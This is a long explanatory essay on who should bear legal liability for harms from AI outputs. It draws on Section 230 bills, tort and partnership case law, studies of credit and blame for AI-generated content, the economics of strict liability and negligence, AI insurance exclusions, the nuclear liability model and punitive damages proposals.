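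A company can still make both arguments in court, because American procedure allows defendants and claimants to plead inconsistent positions in the alternative. The inconsistency matters more to legislators, who can ask why a company that charges for its model's words should have a statutory defence that the words are someone else's.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny Section 230 immunity for claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The wording was so broad that a forum that used a model to translate posts might have lost its protection for what its users wrote. Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent that December, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

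Other legislators want to repeal the statute. A bill that Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced in December 2025 would repeal it two years after the bill becomes law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and neither appears to have done so by early December 2026. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that courts have already weakened the statute more than Congress has.

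Repeal would affect social networks much more than AI companies, because social networks rely on Section 230 every day for posts that users plainly wrote. It would also leave the First Amendment in place. *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a report for Congress, concludes that the Constitution might still block some claims, though it probably protects companies less than the statute does.

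### What a claimant still has to prove

A company that loses Section 230 immunity may still avoid liability. In *Roommates.com*, the court denied the site immunity for its questions, but four years later the same court held that the housing laws didn't apply to choosing a roommate, and the site won.

The Constitution requires public figures such as Starbuck who sue for defamation to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A model's state of mind doesn't count, so Starbuck must show that the people at Google responsible for the outputs knew they were false or were reckless about it. His best evidence is probably two letters that Google's legal department received in July and August 2025, before any of the 22 statements he is suing over. The court hasn't seen the letters, but if they identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff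 did nothing, he has a real argument.

A physically injured person doesn't have to prove that kind of knowledge, but still has to prove negligence or a defective product. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It could make both arguments even if Congress had repealed Section 230.

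## Is there a general principle that whoever takes the benefit must bear the burden?

A company that loses its Section 230 defence owes nothing unless there is also a reason to make it pay. One common reason is that it earns money from its outputs. English lawyers have an old maxim for this idea, *qui sentit commodum sentire debet et onus*, which means that whoever enjoys the advantage ought also to bear the burden.

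The Digest, a sixth-century collection of Roman jurists' writings, states that the advantages of a thing should naturally go to whoever bears its disadvantages. This reverses the English maxim that whoever takes the benefit must bear the burden. AI companies' contracts roughly fit the Roman version, since the customer carries most of the risk and owns the output. The English version would put the burden on the company, because it collects the fee. Since both sides can quote the maxim, it settles very little, but courts and legislatures have built narrower rules on the same idea.

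### Roads, roofs and supermarkets

The most literal application comes from English land law. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1956), a deed let the owners of plots on a Liverpool estate use its private roads and sewers and required them to pay a share of the upkeep. Later buyers had never signed the deed, so nobody could sue them on that promise. The judge held that they still had to pay if they wanted to use the roads and sewers.

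The House of Lords limited this rule in *Rhone v Stephens* in 1994. A deed gave a house and the adjoining cottage rights of support from each other, and separately required the owner of the house to repair a roof. A later owner of the house benefited from the support but didn't have to repair the roof, because the duty to repair was unrelated to the right of support. Lord Templeman refused to recognise a "pure principle" that anyone who benefits from a deed must accept every burden in it.

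A dispute over a supermarket site shows how much a company can keep under these rules. In the Court of Appeal case *Davies & Ors v Jones & Anor* (2009), a pension scheme's trustees had agreed to sell land in Wales to a Mr Jones. The contract let him hold back £100,000 until he had finished clearing the site, then deduct half the cost of the work and pay the trustees the rest. Jones transferred his rights under the contract to Lidl, which bought the land and kept the whole £100,000. The trustees said the work should have cost £30,000, in which case they were owed £85,000.

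The court held that Lidl had no duty to follow the clause, because the deed that gave it Jones's rights did not make them conditional on his obligations. A benefit carries a burden only if:

- the same transaction creates both
- the benefit is conditional on the burden or given in return for it
- the person had a chance to refuse the benefit.

The neighbour in the laundry room could not use this rule against the AI company, because the contract that earns the company three cents does not make the payment conditional on compensating anyone. The rule is more useful to the company, which could argue that a customer who takes outputs under a contract must accept the duties in it.

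### Employers and their staff

Vicarious liability helps strangers more. It makes an employer pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took all reasonable care. Judges have long disagreed about the reason for it. In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court said the core idea is that an employer "taking the benefit" of the activities of someone integrated into its organisation should bear the cost of that person's wrongs.

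The leading Canadian case, *Bazley v. Curry* (1999), puts more weight on risk. A charity ran two homes for troubled children, where staff did everything a parent would do, including bathing the children and putting them to bed. It hired Curry after checking his background and being told he was suitable. He sexually abused children in its care. The Supreme Court of Canada held the charity liable without proof that it had been careless, because the job gave Curry power over the children and so materially increased the risk of abuse.

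Justice McLachlin's two main reasons for such liability were deterrence and a fair, practical remedy for the victim. She limited it to the typical risks of an employer's enterprise, because making the employer pay for wrongs that merely happen at work would turn it into an "involuntary insurer".

The charity asked for an exemption because it made no profit and did work that few others would do. The Supreme Court of Canada refused, reasoning that from the child's point of view, the charity had put him in Curry's care and it was fair that the charity should bear the loss.

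The court reached the opposite result in a companion case, *Jacobi v. Griffiths*. A boys' and girls' club was not liable for assaults by its programme director because, as vLex's *Vicarious Liability Update* explains, organising recreation did not give him enough control over the children or intimacy with them. Both charities benefited from their employee's work, so benefit can't explain why only one had to pay.

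The British case supports the same conclusion. An elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation raped a friend at his home. The UK Supreme Court accepted that his role resembled employment and that his work furthered the organisation's aims. The court still held that the organisation was not liable, because he was not doing that work at the time and was abusing his position as a friend more than his authority as an elder. The friendship would have ended earlier if he had not been an elder, but that was not enough to make the organisation liable.

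Vicarious liability applies to AI only by analogy, because a system that is not a legal person can't commit a tort. Schneier relies on this analogy when he proposes to treat a company's AI agent like an employee. In the laundry-room case, the first candidate for the employer is the retailer, because the assistant follows its instructions and serves its customers. The retailer could reply that it bought a service from an independent business, and that employers are not vicariously liable for true independent contractors. If a court agreed, the model would look more like the provider's employee, sent out to do a job for a client. Both companies benefited from the work, so a court would have to look at who controlled it.

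### Exploding bottles and runaway cars

Product liability has a similar history. Gladys Escola, a waitress, injured her hand when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), most of the judges on the California Supreme Court upheld her award, reasoning that the jury could infer negligence from the accident. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wanted manufacturers to be strictly liable for defective products. The court adopted that rule in 1963, in an opinion by Traynor.

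Traynor argued in 1944 that responsibility should fall where it will best reduce the danger, and that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Spread this way, the cost of an injury that would ruin one waitress adds very little to the price of a bottle. His argument did not depend on Coca-Cola's profits. Later theories of enterprise liability, which hold that a business should bear the cost of the accidents it produces, give much the same reasons. Rabin, in *Some Thoughts on the Ideology of Enterprise Liability*, traces them to the ability to spread losses and respond to incentives for safety.

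French lawyers tried to base a theory of liability on profit. Industrial machines were injuring workers who could not prove that anyone was at fault. In 1896, France's highest civil court held the owner of a tugboat liable for an explosion that killed a mechanic, although the cause was a hidden manufacturing defect. The following year, the jurists Raymond Saleilles and Louis Josserand each published a defence of liability without fault. One version of their theory, called *risque-profit*, holds that whoever profits from an activity should bear the risks it creates. An 1898 law applied the idea to workplace accidents by requiring employers to pay injured workers without proof of fault, but only fixed sums that did not cover the whole loss.

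The theory worked well for factories but badly for private cars, whose drivers can kill someone on a trip that earns them nothing. Some French writers therefore dropped the requirement of profit and argued that whoever creates a danger should answer for it. The courts settled on control as the test for liability. In 1930 they held that the keeper of a thing is liable for the harm it does, even without fault. In 1941 they held that a doctor was not liable after a thief stole his car and killed a postman with it, because the doctor no longer had the use, direction and control of the car.

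In a line of cases that began with exploding oxygen cylinders in the 1950s, French courts have sometimes divided that control into control over a thing's internal structure, which the manufacturer may keep, and control over its use. Coupling by control would divide the laundry-room case in much the same way, without the court needing to know what either company earned.

### Liability for a share of the profits

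For 67 years, English partnership law came close to a pure rule that whoever takes the benefit must bear the burden. In *Waugh v Carver* (1793), ship's agents in different ports agreed to share part of each other's earnings but not to be answerable for each other's losses. The court still held them liable to outsiders as partners, reasoning that someone who takes a share of the profits takes it from the fund that creditors depend on for payment.

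That reasoning would cover an AI company that takes a share of its customers' sales, as OpenAI has discussed doing. Suppose OpenAI collects the $20 million annual royalty from the earlier drug example for ten years, and the manufacturer then goes bankrupt owing money to injured patients. OpenAI will have taken $200 million from a business that cannot pay its victims. But the manufacturer's landlord and suppliers will also have taken money from it, in proportion to their bills. The reasoning in *Waugh* covers nearly everyone a business pays, which is a good reason not to apply it in full.

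In *Cox v Hickman* (1860), the House of Lords rejected the *Waugh* rule. An ironworks had fallen into debt, and its creditors agreed to let trustees run it and pay the old debts out of the profits. A supplier who had not been paid for later deliveries sued two of those creditors as partners. Under *Waugh*, collecting their debts from the profits might have made them liable for the business's new debts. The Lords held that sharing profits was not enough, and that the test was whether the business was being run on the creditors' behalf. In *Parchen v. Anderson* (1885), the Montana Supreme Court said that profit sharing had become evidence, rather than proof, that someone was a principal in the business.

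Most American states have since adopted a version of the Revised Uniform Partnership Act. It defines a partnership as two or more people carrying on a business for profit as co-owners, whether or not they meant to form one. Anyone who receives a share of the profits is presumed to be a partner, unless the money is payment for something else, such as:

- a debt or the interest on a loan
- wages or an independent contractor's services
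- rent
- the sale of property.

Sharing gross returns, meaning income before costs, does not by itself create a partnership. Britain's Partnership Act 1890 contains the same rule in its *Rules for determining existence of partnership*.

This matters because OpenAI's finance chief spoke of taking a portion of a drug's sales, not its profits. Suppose a drug sells for $1 billion a year and costs $600 million to make and market. A royalty of 2% of sales and a 5% share of profits would both pay $20 million. If the manufacturer also had to pay injured patients $300 million, its profit would fall from $400 million to $100 million. The profit share would then pay $5 million, while the royalty would still pay $20 million.

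| | 2% of sales | 5% of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Income in a year without injuries | $20 million | $20 million |
| Income in a year with injuries | $20 million | $5 million |
| Presumed to be a partner in the US? | No | Yes, unless an exception applies |

The company that takes a share of profits has already lost $15 million because of the injuries and might also have to pay the patients, while a company that takes a share of sales loses nothing and faces no presumption. This is backwards as a rule about fairness, but it makes more sense as a way of identifying owners, because an owner is normally left with whatever remains after the business has paid its costs.

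An AI company that takes a share of profits could probably still avoid the presumption of partnership by arguing that the money was payment for its services. But the wording of the contract might not protect it if it also helped to run the business. *Does a partnership exist?*, guidance from the British tax authority HMRC, says that no single factor is likely to be conclusive, including a statement in the contract that the parties are not partners. In *Walker West Developments Ltd v F J Emmett Ltd*, reported by Estates Gazette, a property developer and a builder had agreed to share profits but said nothing about losses. The court found a partnership because they were developing the land and selling the houses together.

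If OpenAI and a drug company chose research targets together, ran the trials together and split the profits, they might be partners. Each would then be liable for the whole $300 million. A royalty alone would not make OpenAI a partner, even if it paid unusually well. OpenAI would still be a supplier.

### Can a company take credit without taking blame?

AI companies take credit for what their models achieve, as well as making money from them. In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré offered a reason why credit and responsibility should go together. He compared acting to placing a bet. People can't fully control the results of their actions, but they take credit for good outcomes and must accept responsibility for bad ones. Honoré thought this was fair because most people gain more than they lose over time. It also lets people think of their achievements as their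 own.

Honoré called this "outcome responsibility" and did not think it always created a duty to compensate. The law requires something more for that duty, such as fault or an activity that carries a special risk.

His argument fits AI companies quite well. A company that answers millions of questions can expect its good and bad luck to even out, unlike a person who makes one large mistake. If Anthropic takes credit for an enzyme system its agents found, it can't fairly say that a dangerous result from a similar search was nobody's doing. A company that loses money might object that the bet is unfair because it never wins, but it chose to sell answers, whereas ordinary people have to act in order to live.

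The main challenge to this symmetry comes from work on the people who use AI. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that a person needs effort, talent or sacrifice to earn credit for a good result, but can deserve blame for a bad one just by being careless. Someone who types a short prompt and publishes the answer without reading it may therefore deserve blame if the answer is harmful but very little credit if it is useful.

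Some people worry that relying on AI will create "achievement gaps", in which work gets done but nobody can be proud of it. An employee who supervises a model might get the blame for its mistakes but no credit for its successes.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, then ran an experiment with 1,802 participants in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. The post turns out to be full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a personalised model fine-tuned on Robin's own writing. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from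 0 to 100.

The table shows how the average rating changed when Robin used AI. An asterisk marks differences large enough to be statistically significant.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

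In all three countries, Robin received less credit with a standard model than without AI, but not significantly less blame. In Britain, Robin received more blame. Robin regained most of the lost credit with a personalised model in Britain and the United States, apparently because participants saw the output as based on Robin's own work. In China, Robin's credit did not differ significantly between the two models. Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error spoiled its no-AI results, but participants there also gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using a personalised model than a standard one.

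In every version, participants gave more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. Earp and colleagues warn against relying on that comparison, because 60 points of blame may not mean the same as 60 points of credit. Robin was also careless in every version, so the study can't show how people would judge a user who had checked the post properly. The researchers excluded 30% of the British participants, mostly for failing a question about how the models work, and those who remained may have understood AI better than the public does.

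More importantly for liability, the participants could judge only Robin, not the company that made the model. One American wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility", which is close to what the companies' terms say. But the company may also be responsible, since two parties can be to blame for the same harm.

The asymmetry also affects companies and users differently. Building a model takes years of skilled work, so the company meets the higher standard for credit that Robin failed. If it was careless, it also meets the lower standard for blame. The argument separates credit from blame for users, but a careless company earns both, though only for the parts of an output that its work shaped.

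### Benefit without control

A rule based on benefit alone would make too many people liable. The electricity company that powers the data centre earns something from the chlorine answer, as does the firm that bottles the cleaning products, but neither caused the advice or could have corrected it. In *Ruabon Steamship Co v The London Assurance Co* (1900), Lord Halsbury gave the example of a man who cuts down a wood and so improves his neighbour's view. Under a general duty to pay for benefits, the neighbour would have to contribute to the cost of felling it. The shipowners in that case had their ship surveyed while it was in dry dock for a repair that their insurers were paying for, and they did not have to share the cost of the dock.

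Users benefit too, often more than the company. In the earlier example, the retailer's assistant gave ten million cleaning answers a year, which led to ten injuries and $1 million in losses. The provider received $300,000 in fees. Suppose the answers brought the retailer $3 million in profit, and each was worth 50 cents to the shopper who got it free, or $5 million in total. If the losses were divided in proportion to benefit, the provider would owe about $36,000, the retailer $361,000 and the shoppers $602,000.

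Charging the shoppers is less absurd than it sounds, because it comes to six cents an answer. If the law made the companies pay the whole $1 million, shoppers would probably end up paying part of it anyway through higher prices. But this is an argument for spreading the cost of injuries, as insurance does, and not for singling out the companies because they profit.

Profit is also a poor measure of what a company owes. A provider that spends $2 for every $1 it earns makes no profit, so under a rule based on profit it would owe the neighbour nothing. This could continue for years while investors paid for its growth. A rule based on revenue would make that provider pay, but a company that gave its model away would still owe nothing, however dangerous the model was. The charity in *Bazley* made no profit either, but the court held it liable because it had created the risk while pursuing its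 own aims.

Benefit is therefore a reason for liability only when combined with control and the creation of risk. Control and risk identify who could be liable, which rules out the electricity company. Benefit then helps explain why it is fair for the company that created and controlled the risk to bear the loss even if it took reasonable care, since it chose to run the risk for its own purposes and the neighbour did not. Without the element of benefit, strict liability would look like a penalty for doing something useful.

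On this view, both companies in the laundry-room case might have to bear the burden. The provider trained the model and sold access to it, and the retailer offered it to shoppers to sell more bottles. The shopper also had some control but was only trying to clean a wall, so ordinary negligence seems a fairer standard for them.

The hardest case is a volunteer who releases a free model that others use to cause harm. The volunteer created a risk but gained little from it, and has no customers to spread the cost across. The EU directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software protects such volunteers, but not necessarily a company that collects personal data instead of a fee. Benefit is a threshold for liability under the directive, and its size beyond that threshold does not affect what a supplier owes.

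The provider's liability also shouldn't be limited to what it earned from the answer. An employer's liability isn't limited to what it earned from the employee's work that day, nor was Buick's limited to its profit on one car. If the model's chemistry was wrong from the start, the provider could fairly owe most of the $100,000, even though it earned three cents from the answer.

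## Would making AI firms pay for harms make AI safer, or only scarcer?

It may be fair to make the provider pay most of the neighbour's $100,000, but the rule could still do more harm than good if it drove useful services off the market. Economists separate liability's effect on how much care a company takes with each answer, such as whether it checks cleaning advice for dangerous mixtures, from its effect on how many answers the company sells. More care makes AI safer, while selling fewer answers makes it scarcer but also reduces injuries.

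### Care and activity

Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a judge, set out the economic approach in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. He wanted liability to minimise the combined cost of accidents, accident prevention and the legal system, according to *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect* (Hylton, 2024). He would usually place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost.

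In the earlier example of the retailer's assistant, the better filter would cost one cent an answer, plus about a cent of shoppers' time, and would cut the cost of injuries from ten cents an answer to two. If shoppers instead spent 30 seconds checking each answer, and their time was worth $30 an hour, that would cost 25 cents an answer, more than the injuries. The cheapest cost avoider is therefore whichever company can install the filter.

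Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that Calabresi's idea works best when one party can prevent the accident alone. Often both sides should take some care. A shopper who is sure of full compensation has less reason to read the warning on the bottle, so economists usually combine strict liability with a defence that the victim was careless. That defence wouldn't apply to the neighbour, who only walked into a laundry room.

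In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, the economist Steven Shavell (1980) showed that the two main liability rules can each give a company enough reason to take care. Under strict liability, the filter saves the company eight cents in damages for every cent it costs. Under negligence, installing the filter frees the company from liability.

Negligence and strict liability differ in who pays for the injuries that the filter doesn't prevent. Suppose those injuries cost two cents an answer, each answer costs three cents to produce plus one for the filter, and competition keeps the price equal to the seller's costs. Under negligence, the price is four cents and the injured neighbours bear the other two. Under strict liability, the price is six cents. A retailer that values an answer at five cents would buy it under negligence, even though its total cost to everyone is at least six. Shavell's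 example is a taxi firm whose careful drivers still hit some pedestrians. If the firm doesn't pay for those accidents, its fares are too low, so it carries too many passengers and hits too many people.

Some scarcity is therefore desirable, because it removes answers that do more harm than good. But it is hard to avoid losing valuable answers too.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason to take precautions that a court can't see. To find negligence, a judge or jury has to know what the company did and what it should have done, but they may never learn how many hours its staff spent testing the AI's answers about household chemistry. Under strict liability, the company has to weigh the value of those hours itself. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that negligence does too little to discourage people from choosing a riskier version of an activity,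 such as driving an SUV instead of a small car, if they do it carefully. A retailer makes a similar choice when it uses a chatbot that answers freely instead of one that only quotes product labels.

But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that delivering a dollar to a victim costs at least another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. Strict liability brings more claims, but negligence claims tend to cost more each because the parties argue about whether the defendant took enough care, so it is unclear which rule is cheaper overall. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that private insurance is a more efficient way to cover unexpected losses, as it already does for medical bills. The neighbour's health insurer could pay the hospital before a lawsuit was resolved. However, unless the insurer recovered the money from the companies, the price of an answer would not include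 the cost of the injury.

### Informed customers and strangers

Liability matters less when customers know the risks they are taking. Shavell's example is food poisoning. Suppose a restaurant meal costs $20 and carries a risk of illness that diners would pay $1 to avoid. Diners who know the risk treat the meal as costing $21. A restaurant that removes the risk for 40 cents a meal can charge $20.40 and win their business, even if no court would make it pay for an illness.

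If diners know only the average risk at all restaurants, they can't tell that this one is safer, so it can't charge the extra 40 cents and has no reason to spend it. If they also underestimate the average risk, they eat out too often.

A business that can test a model thoroughly is much like the informed diner, so there is a reasonable case for letting its contract decide who bears its losses. Most consumers probably know at most the average error rate, and they may underestimate it.

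Even a neighbour who knew exactly how often the model gets chemistry wrong couldn't pay less for the answer or choose a safer assistant, because someone else is the customer. The neighbour also couldn't bargain with the provider beforehand, since neither knows who will be hurt. An assistant that is cheap for shoppers and dangerous only to their neighbours could sell very well. The neighbour's loss is an externality, meaning it falls on someone outside the sale, and the seller has no market incentive to reduce it.

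### When full liability removes a useful service

Activities also benefit people who don't pay for them, which complicates the case for strict liability. Suppose an AI company runs a service that finds flaws in its customers' software. The service is worth $100,000 a year to customers, who pay that much for it, and it costs $60,000 a year to run. Some of the flaws are in code that other people also use, and those people get repairs worth $30,000 a year for free. But the service occasionally damages strangers' systems, and over many years the harm averages $50,000 a year. Tighter controls would cost $12,000 a year and cut the average harm to $35,000.

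| Rule | Profit without controls | Profit with controls | Company's choice | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 40 | 28 | Operates without controls | 20 |
| Pays 40% of the harm | 20 | 14 | Operates without controls | 20 |
| Pays all the harm | −10 | −7 | Withdraws the service | 0 |
| Pays all the harm and receives 30 for the unpaid benefit | 20 | 23 | Operates with controls | 23 |

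With the controls, the service brings society 130 in benefits (100 to customers and 30 to others) and 107 in costs (60 to run it, 12 for the controls and 35 in harm), a net gain of 23. Full liability would shut the service down, because the company would pay for the harm to others but earn nothing from the benefit to them. Charging the company for only 40% of the harm keeps the service running, but the controls would then save it 6 and cost it 12, so it would have no financial reason to adopt them.

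No other percentage reliably solves the problem, because a lower rate makes up for the benefit the company isn't paid for but also weakens its incentive to take care. The company will pay for the controls only if it bears more than 80% of the harm, and above 80% it loses money with or without them. If the controls cost 8 instead of 12, any share from about 54% to 91% would keep the service running and make it safer. A single rate can sometimes do both, but a legislature couldn't count on finding it.

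Paying for the benefit separately avoids this conflict. The legal scholar Ariel Porat argued in 2009 that the law should let people claim payment for some benefits they provide unasked. Courts have been reluctant to allow such claims, as Lord Halsbury's example of the neighbour's improved view suggests. Governments already reward some unpaid benefits through research grants and tax credits. For AI, someone would have to measure the 30, and the company would have an incentive to exaggerate it.

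A negligence rule is another solution. If a court knew that the controls cost 12 and prevented 15 of harm, it would find the company negligent for not installing them. The company would therefore install them, owe nothing for the remaining harm and earn 28, and society would gain the full 23. But the strangers would bear the remaining 35 of harm. A negligence rule would also keep the service running if nobody got free repairs, even though society would then lose 7 a year. Full liability would rightly end the service in that case.

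### Lions, zoos and gas pipelines

In *Duty in Tort Law*, the law professor Keith Hylton argues for strict liability when an activity's harms to outsiders substantially exceed its benefits to them, and for negligence when the two are roughly equal. A lion in a back garden endangers the neighbours and does little for them, so its owner is strictly liable even if the cage is strong. Some courts apply only negligence to zoos, which offer the public much more. The software service is closer to the zoo, because its harm of 35 is not far above its unpaid benefit of 30.

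In *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), Hylton also considers whether people impose similar risks on each other. Drivers do, so making them strictly liable to each other would change little. The neighbour poses no comparable risk to an AI company, which is a point in favour of strict liability.

Shavell would apply strict liability more widely. American courts usually reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, would drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. One of his examples is the transmission of natural gas. Hylton lists gas pipelines among the activities whose benefits to the public justify a milder rule.

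They disagree about how much of the benefit the price already captures. Most people who benefit from gas pay a gas bill, and the bill could rise to cover the harm from explosions. The same reasoning largely applies to AI. If an answer is worth 50 cents to a retailer, raising its price from four cents to six won't stop the retailer from buying it. A large benefit to paying customers is therefore no reason for lenient liability. The benefits that count in favor of leniency are those the company can't charge for, such as repairs to shared software or a published scientific discovery.

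*The Domain of Torts* argues that courts already make a similar distinction. They make a defendant who seeks a purely private benefit pay for risks that the victim doesn't impose in return, however valuable the benefit, but they weigh costs against benefits when the benefit is public. The same AI model can be used for both purposes, such as selling cleaning products and repairing public software. Courts could judge each use separately, but that would make it harder for a provider to predict its liability and set one price.

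### Harms larger than the company's assets

Strict liability can't work as intended if the company can't pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and the bankruptcy of Character Technologies shows that it happens in practice.

Suppose a product has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $2 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution reduces expected harm by $5 million, so the company should take it. But if the company has only $300 million, that is the most it can lose. Halving the risk then saves it only $1.5 million, so it is better off skipping the precaution.

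Shavell shows that a negligence rule can work better here. If taking the $2 million precaution removes all liability, the company will take it, because it otherwise faces a 1% chance of losing $300 million, an expected loss of $3 million. A company with only $100 million would still skip it, because its expected loss would be $1 million.

Insurance can help, but poorly funded companies have little reason to buy enough. A firm with $10,000 that insures itself against a $100,000 claim pays mainly to cover $90,000 that it could never have lost. Requiring insurance by law makes companies more careful if insurers can see what precautions each company takes and charge accordingly. If insurers can't, the requirement may make companies less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and the premium is the same whatever precautions the company takes.

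Insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses for general business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. Verisk's definition of generative AI, quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any trained system that can create "text, images, audio, video or code". If the hardware retailer's policy has the broadest of these clauses, its insurer could refuse to pay for the chlorine injury.

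Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) reports that another insurer, Berkley, introduced an exclusion it calls "absolute". The law firm, which writes for policyholders, adds that other policies may still cover some losses involving AI. By July, insurers were filing more exclusions with regulators, though Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cautioned that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use them. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Many policies don't mention AI, and Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this could lead to disputes over claims.

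Meanwhile, a small market for AI insurance is developing. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from underperforming AI tools. It pays when a tool does worse than the insurer expected, so an error within the expected rate might not be covered. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. This would let Harbor see what precautions its customers take, which insurers must be able to do for compulsory insurance to work. But Harbor has raised only $10 million, enough to compensate 100 people with injuries like the neighbour's.

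*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses occur by chance, can be estimated and are limited in size. An AI shop assistant's mistakes could meet these conditions once insurers have a few years of claims data. A flaw in a model that thousands of businesses use is harder to insure because they might all claim at once.

### The nuclear model

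The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident, and companies wouldn't build reactors without protection from having to pay for one. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combines compulsory insurance, a shared fund and a cap on liability.

Since 2024, the operator of each large nuclear reactor has had to buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all operators contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor they run, for a total of roughly $16 billion across about 95 reactors. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to help any victims who remain unpaid. Operators have never had to make these contributions. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the insurance limit.

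*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for the most serious AI accidents. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for these accidents up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. The paper argues that the cap wouldn't weaken developers' incentives to prevent accidents much, because a company's assets already limit what it can pay, and that the cap would keep insurance premiums affordable for an industry that benefits the public.

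The argument about assets holds for a start-up but not for a company like Google, which could pay far more than most caps would require. Like the 40% rate in the software example, a cap would help keep such a company's service running but reduce its incentive to take care. Nuclear operators also need a licence and have inspectors on site, so safety doesn't depend on liability alone. The American system places the burden on the company that runs the reactor, and the closest equivalent to that company in AI is often the deployer.

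The shared fund is probably the most useful part of the nuclear liability system for AI to copy. Every operator might have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry created its own body to inspect members' plants.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

Some AI disasters could cost more than any fund could cover, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known proposal for dealing with them. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with using dynamite or keeping a tiger, where people must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. Whether courts would accept the comparison may depend on whether they define the activity as using AI, which is common, or as training the most capable models, which only a few companies do.

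*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of a longer paper, identifies two weaknesses in current American law: claimants have to prove negligence, and the law limits punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. A 2026 talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) set out Weil's proposals to make AI companies strictly liable, require more insurance as models gain dangerous capabilities, and use punitive damages to cover risks that nobody can insure.

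Economists already accept damages above the actual loss as a way to make up for victims who never claim. If only one chlorine victim in four learns that a chatbot was involved, the company should pay that victim $400,000 for a $100,000 injury, so that it pays for the harm to all four. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil applies similar reasoning to disasters so large that the company couldn't pay, or that no court would survive. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such disasters, and would make companies pay for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens.

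Suppose a model has a weakness that creates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, which is an expected harm of $10 million. The same weakness has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $5 million. To make the company face the whole expected cost of the disaster, a court would have to add $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurred, because 1% of $1 billion is $10 million.

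That is 200 times the compensation, and if the jury thought the disaster ten times more likely, the award would be $10 billion. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy constitutional due process. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this objection and adds that courts may struggle to find smaller accidents that reliably indicate a larger risk, and that companies may not learn much from such awards. Some states also forbid insurance against punitive damages, so Weil's insurance requirement might not cover them without a change in the law.

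The paper instead proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. The government would charge companies fees based on their risk and return the money to the industry for safety research. Companies would pay before any accident, which should give them a clearer signal. But the government would have to estimate the same one-in-a-million probability that Weil's jury would. It could use better experts, but could also come under pressure to keep the fees low.

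Another objection is that companies would concentrate on preventing the small accidents that trigger punitive damages and neglect the larger danger. Weil accepts in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this could happen. He proposes making the damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. This is a sensible aim, but the jury would have to estimate a second number that nobody has measured.

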